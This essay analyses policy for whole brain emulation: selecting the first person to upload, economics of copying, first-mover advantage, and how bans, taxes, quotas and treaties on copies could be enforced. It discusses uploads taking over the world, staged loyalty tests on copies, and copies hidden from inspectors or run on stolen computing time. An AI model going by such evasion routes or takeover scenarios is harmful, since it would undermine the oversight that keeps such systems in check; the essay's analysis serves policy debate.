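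Tedious tests would not deter an applicant who badly wants power, because they would sit through any questionnaire and could guess the right answers. Good behaviour is harder to fake when living with others, but someone who hopes to become immortal might keep it up for a year.

The paper also proposes lifelong support for the donor, whose secrets the researchers could read from the emulation. This assumes the donor survives. If the first scans destroy the brain, the project would have to choose either healthy people willing to give up their bodies or people who have already died. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after legal death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains. Researchers could not interview these patients or ask them to live with the team for a year.

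The paper's conclusion goes beyond good character and says the first person emulated should have experience in AI research and understand the dangers of superintelligence, because the first emulation's most important task would be to develop safeguards for humanity. Ideally, the project would upload a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaved badly. This follows from the premise, but it leaves very few candidates. Many of them would probably be advising the project, which would exclude them under the paper's own rule.

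Shulman proposed in 2010 shaping the character of early emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". The tests would be the staged situations he proposed for checking copies' loyalty. Unlike an applicant who lives with the researchers and knows they are watching, a copy need not know it is being tested.

These tests come after the scan, so if a copy fails, the project may have ended somebody's biological life to create a person it doesn't trust. The project could retire that copy and run it at a thousandth of human speed for less than $9 a year, at the running costs used earlier, but it would have to pay for another scan.

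### One ideal person or many

Suppose a project tests a million applicants for benevolence and scans the highest scorer. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how benevolently people behave once they have great power, the chance that the winner is less benevolent than the average person is about 0.25 per cent. If the correlation is 0.3, the chance is about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the true correlation, because nobody has held the kind of power that a heavily copied person might have.

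A group is safer if its members can restrain one another. If each person chosen has a 6 per cent chance of being a bad choice, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are bad choices is about 0.2 per cent. A team from one small profession would be less safe, because its members probably share blind spots. Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people from different ethnic and cultural backgrounds, but for other reasons. They think people would more readily accept an emulation who knows their language and traditions, and that the donors would have company in a situation nobody else has faced.

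A project could go further and draw a thousand people by lot. A lottery is hard to rig, and it doesn't favour people who seek power. But it would also pick some cruel people. If scanning were destructive, most of those drawn would refuse, so the people copied would not be a random sample.

However the project chose its thousand people, market demand would then determine how many copies each had. Suppose they differ in ability as a random group would, each standard deviation of ability raises productivity by 10 per cent, and the elasticity of substitution is 100. The most able person would typically have around fifteen copies for every copy of the second most able, and those copies would make up most of the workforce. In his closing remarks in the Hanson and Hughes debate, Hanson expected far more male than female copies, because men now dominate the top levels of achievement that employers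 would copy. Even if a project scanned equal numbers of men and women, the copies would stay balanced only if someone controlled the copying.

### Who would have the authority to choose

Feygin and colleagues want humanity to choose "together, as a global community", but they reject a popular vote and leave the judging to the research team. They look for the qualities of a Supreme Court justice but don't adopt the process for choosing one, in which the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Dividing the decision would be better. One body could set the criteria, another could pick the candidates, and a third could veto anyone it found dangerous.

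No such bodies exist, so the first group with a working machine would probably choose. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 exchange on Hanson's blog that included Shulman, the economist James Miller expected rich individuals and firms to build the first emulation for the prestige, even at a large loss. He supposed that a group with $300 million needed only a thousand hours of computing to prove its success, so it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of spare hardware for that time. A billionaire who paid for this could name himself as the original.

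Governments might take the decision away from him. Shulman thought a state would probably nationalise a project that attracted attention, and Miller expected governments to spend trillions on emulation once they saw it coming. Military planners would then choose the first originals, and they would have little reason to prefer someone passive who dislikes conflict.

### Whether a good first choice would last

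Choosing carefully whom to copy first would matter for a long time if the first project kept its lead, and Shulman argued that it could. Once a project's emulations can design better emulations for less than human engineers cost, the project can rent hardware and run a huge research staff. Each software improvement makes the staff cheaper to run, so the project can afford more researchers. It would do best to keep its methods secret, because others would copy the technology once the project sold it.

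Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a profitable product makes a firm rich, but rivals with money can invest in research too, and using its own emulations costs the firm whatever it could have earned by renting them out. Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all it needed. Shulman replied that the first project's secret gives it a far higher return on each dollar of research, and that borrowing works only if lenders trust that they will be repaid and that no government will seize the project. Who is right depends largely on how long only one team understands the technology, since Hanson's argument fits a technology that others can license or imitate.

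Even a short lead could give fast emulations a long time to design safety measures. Salamon pointed out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. With a lead of that length, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand years of their own time. But if Hanson is right about ageing minds, the project would have to pass the work to fresh copies repeatedly, and each would have to learn what the earlier ones had done.

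After the lead ends, competition would work against generosity. Suppose one clan charges 10 per cent more than its running costs and gives the extra to poor humans, while an equally able clan charges only its running costs. The cheaper clan would have about 14,000 copies for each copy in the generous one at an elasticity of 100, but fewer than three at an elasticity of 10. Whether generosity survives therefore depends on how easily workers can replace each other, as does the number of people employers copy.

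People copied later could also displace even a selfish clan by being better workers. Founders chosen for kindness would have to outcompete the most productive people alive, who were not selected for it. The founders' influence would last only if they used their lead to write lasting laws, or if some authority decided who could be copied. Shulman hoped that well-chosen early emulations would form a single world order and prevent this competition.

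### Does delay make the outcome less equal?

In 1994, Hanson opposed delay partly because better computers would give the first clans a bigger lead. He also thought a late transition would be more sudden and more likely to cause military and social instability.

Suppose a scan costs $100 million and the hardware for one copy costs $1 million. Scanning a newcomer then costs as much as making 100 extra copies of an established worker. If ten years of delay make hardware 16 times cheaper but leave the price of scanning unchanged, the scan costs as much as 1,600 extra copies, and fewer newcomers will find it worthwhile. If scanning also becomes 16 times cheaper, the ratio stays at 100. Hanson's argument therefore depends on delay holding back scanning more than it holds back computers.

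Research on brain mapping would probably continue through a ban on copying people, because medicine has its own uses for better brain maps. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes three recent advances that could allow researchers to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. One of them uses a swellable polymer to enlarge brain tissue to twenty times its normal size. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, so scanning still needs to get much cheaper. Correcting errors in the map is also expensive. In the biggest human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, which would mean 300 billion hours of work for a whole brain. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, automation should remove most of that cost.

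Cheaper hardware would still let the first copies run faster. A clan with a one-year head start gains ten years of experience at ten times human speed, and 160 years at 160 times. This part of Hanson's argument holds no matter how cheap scans become, until the clan's members grow too old to learn.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that developing brain emulation sooner is probably safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. If laboratories had ten thousand scans in storage when the cell models began to work, ten thousand people could enter the market together, instead of a few dozen getting a head start. At $8.6 billion a scan, that would cost $86 trillion, so scanning would have to become very cheap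 first.

Some people now want to hurry for a different reason. Software copied from human brains might share human values, so the Foresight Institute has held workshops on whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to reduce the risk from AI. But Salamon noted that faster computers, better brain imaging and better neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI, and she was unsure whether they would help emulation or brain-like AI more.

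In arguing for speed, Hanson also assumes that a delay would be wasted. Governments could use a ten-year delay to spread share ownership more widely, set up a selection body and agree on inspections. If they did nothing, the delay would probably do as much harm as he feared.

### Should people allow a takeover at all?

Seth Baum, who studies risks to civilisation, raised this question in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a response to Hanson's book. He thinks Hanson is too optimistic that humans could live on their investments. He expects that cleverer uploads would find a way to take all the income, and that humans would die out without welfare payments. His greatest worry is that uploads might not be conscious, so the experiences that make life worth living could disappear if uploads replaced us. Scientists can't yet determine whether that would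 happen.

Baum also fears that copies crowded into a few giant cities would be easy to wipe out with a few large bombs. Backups elsewhere would reduce that danger, since a bomb would then destroy only hardware and a few minutes of memory. Backups would not address the risk that uploads aren't conscious. Even a modest chance of that is a strong reason not to let uploads replace humanity entirely, but a weaker reason against having some copies, as long as humans survive alongside them.

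Baum doesn't call for an immediate ban. Slowing the research that leads to emulation would also slow progress in medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection, and he thinks the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks.

### Hughes and Hanson on population control

In his debate with Hanson, Hughes defended limits on copying as a normal part of politics. He argued that the right to reproduce must be balanced against other rights, and that a world without ageing would need limits on ordinary births too. He described Hanson's scenario as a version of runaway AI, with "individual viral egos" in place of one machine. Hanson said only population controls far more draconian than China's could keep copies' wages high. Stopping selection for people willing to live on very little would also require a strict limit on the number of copies of each person.

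Hughes first objected that safety laws, taxes and minimum wages also raise pay. He later agreed that such rules would reduce the number of copies, and compared them to laws that require children to attend school. Those laws make children less profitable to their parents, so people have fewer, and few people regard the children who were never born as victims.

The number of copies a high wage would prevent depends on how much less work employers buy as pay rises. If they buy 1 per cent less for every 1 per cent rise, raising wages tenfold would cut a trillion copies to 100 billion. If they buy 2 per cent less, it would leave 10 billion. Hanson thinks labour would take a larger share of income as wages fell, which implies that employers would buy more than 1 per cent less work for each 1 per cent rise.

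Hanson thought these missing lives were a real loss, though not a decisive one. His book reassures readers that near-subsistence wages have been normal for nearly all humans and animals in history. Caplan argued on Econlib that a middle-class parent would feel worse on hearing this about their own child. But the parent is comparing a poor life with the better life the same child could have had. A quota prevents the poor copy from existing, and that choice is harder to judge. Doubts about whether copies are conscious weaken Hanson's argument, because preventing copies that feel nothing does them no harm.

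Hanson guessed that regulation could raise pay at most tenfold, which implies that governments could not make hiding a copy cost more than about nine times as much as running it. If hardware costs $1 and the legal wage is $10, an employer gains by hiding a copy unless hiding it costs more than $9. Drug laws raise the street price of cocaine to much more than ten times its price where it is made, although they don't stop people from buying it. Copies would be easier to smuggle than cocaine because they are data, but harder to hide once running because they need computers and power.

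Hughes compared the problem to speeding. He broke the speed limit on his way to work every day but had received only two tickets in ten years. If cars reported their own speed, enforcement would be cheap, and the public would have to decide whether it really wanted the law. He thought voters would face the same choice about copying if surveillance were cheap, and he admitted that democracies sometimes choose badly.

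### What each kind of limit needs

A ban, a cap on the number of copies, a tax and a quota for each person need different amounts of policing because cheating is more profitable under some than others. The table assumes that running a copy costs $1 an hour, and that hiring a human for the same work would cost $50 an hour if copying were illegal.

| Measure | What officials must detect | What an employer gains per hour from one hidden copy |
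|---|---|---|
| Ban on copies | Any computer running a person | $49 |
| Cap on the total number, which raises pay to $10 | Any computer running an unregistered copy | $9 |
| Tax of 50 per cent on running costs | Computing hardware, whatever it runs | 50 cents |
| Quota of one million copies of each original | Which original each copy came from | About 15 cents |

A ban offers the largest reward for cheating, although it would be fairly easy to enforce at first. If one emulation fills the memory of several thousand top chips, only large data centres could run any, and inspectors could visit them. Inspectors may already be watching these centres if the world restricted ordinary AI before emulation arrived. Once a copy fits in a small machine, they would have to search everywhere. Hanson thought some people might copy in secret even under a world government, perhaps using cryptography to hide.

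A tax would be less intrusive because governments could collect it from the makers and owners of hardware without knowing what each computer runs, though it would then fall on ordinary software too. Hanson preferred taxes to bans because total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. A 50 per cent tax would cut the number of copies by a third if employers hired in inverse proportion to cost, but it would not raise the copies' pay after tax. David Brin, commenting on the Hanson and Hughes debate, suggested that a tax on rapid copying would encourage copies to invest more in fewer descendants. He also warned that copies would probably think it immoral for the humans who own the computers to stop them from copying themselves.

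A quota on copies of each original is meant to prevent concentration of power and does not address wages. With a quota of one million copies per original, a workforce of a trillion would need a million originals, and no clan could staff an army of billions. Little output would be lost. If employers could choose from everybody alive, and productivity rose by 10 per cent per standard deviation of ability, as assumed earlier, the millionth ablest person would be only about 13 per cent less productive than the thousandth. An employer who hid extra copies of the ablest people would therefore gain little. The quota requires cheap scanning, since a million scans at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion. Officials would also need a register of originals, and clans might try to pass off slightly altered copies as different people.

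Quotas would not stop someone who wants hidden copies for a coup, because a secret army is worth far more to its owner than 15 cents an hour. Officials would still have to inspect computers to find these copies, but they would be looking for a few large groups rather than every employer with a spare machine.

Any of these measures would need to cover more than one country, as Hanson and Hughes agreed wage rules would. Miller feared a prisoner's dilemma between the American and Chinese militaries, in which both would prefer that everyone go slowly but each would gain by racing, whatever the other did. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win. His view is more plausible if emulation mainly makes countries richer, since rich neighbours can trade, and less plausible if a few months' lead brings military control.

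A treaty's enforcers could detect large-scale cheating more easily than small-scale cheating. A secret emulation economy that started with one megawatt of power and doubled every month would use about four gigawatts after a year, the output of four large nuclear reactors, and satellites could detect the heat. They would not detect a hundred copies designing weapons in a basement. Finding those would take on-site inspectors, such as the joint teams of copies that Shulman proposed.

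Theft of computing time could defeat a treaty limiting copying even if every government honours it. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, and likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. A clan that could break into other people's computers would need no hardware of its own, so it would pay no hardware tax and inspectors would have no suspicious building to visit. Eckersley and Sandberg also think that openly published emulation software would be safer if computers are secure, but possibly more dangerous if they are not. Governments that want to limit copying would therefore need to secure ordinary computers first.
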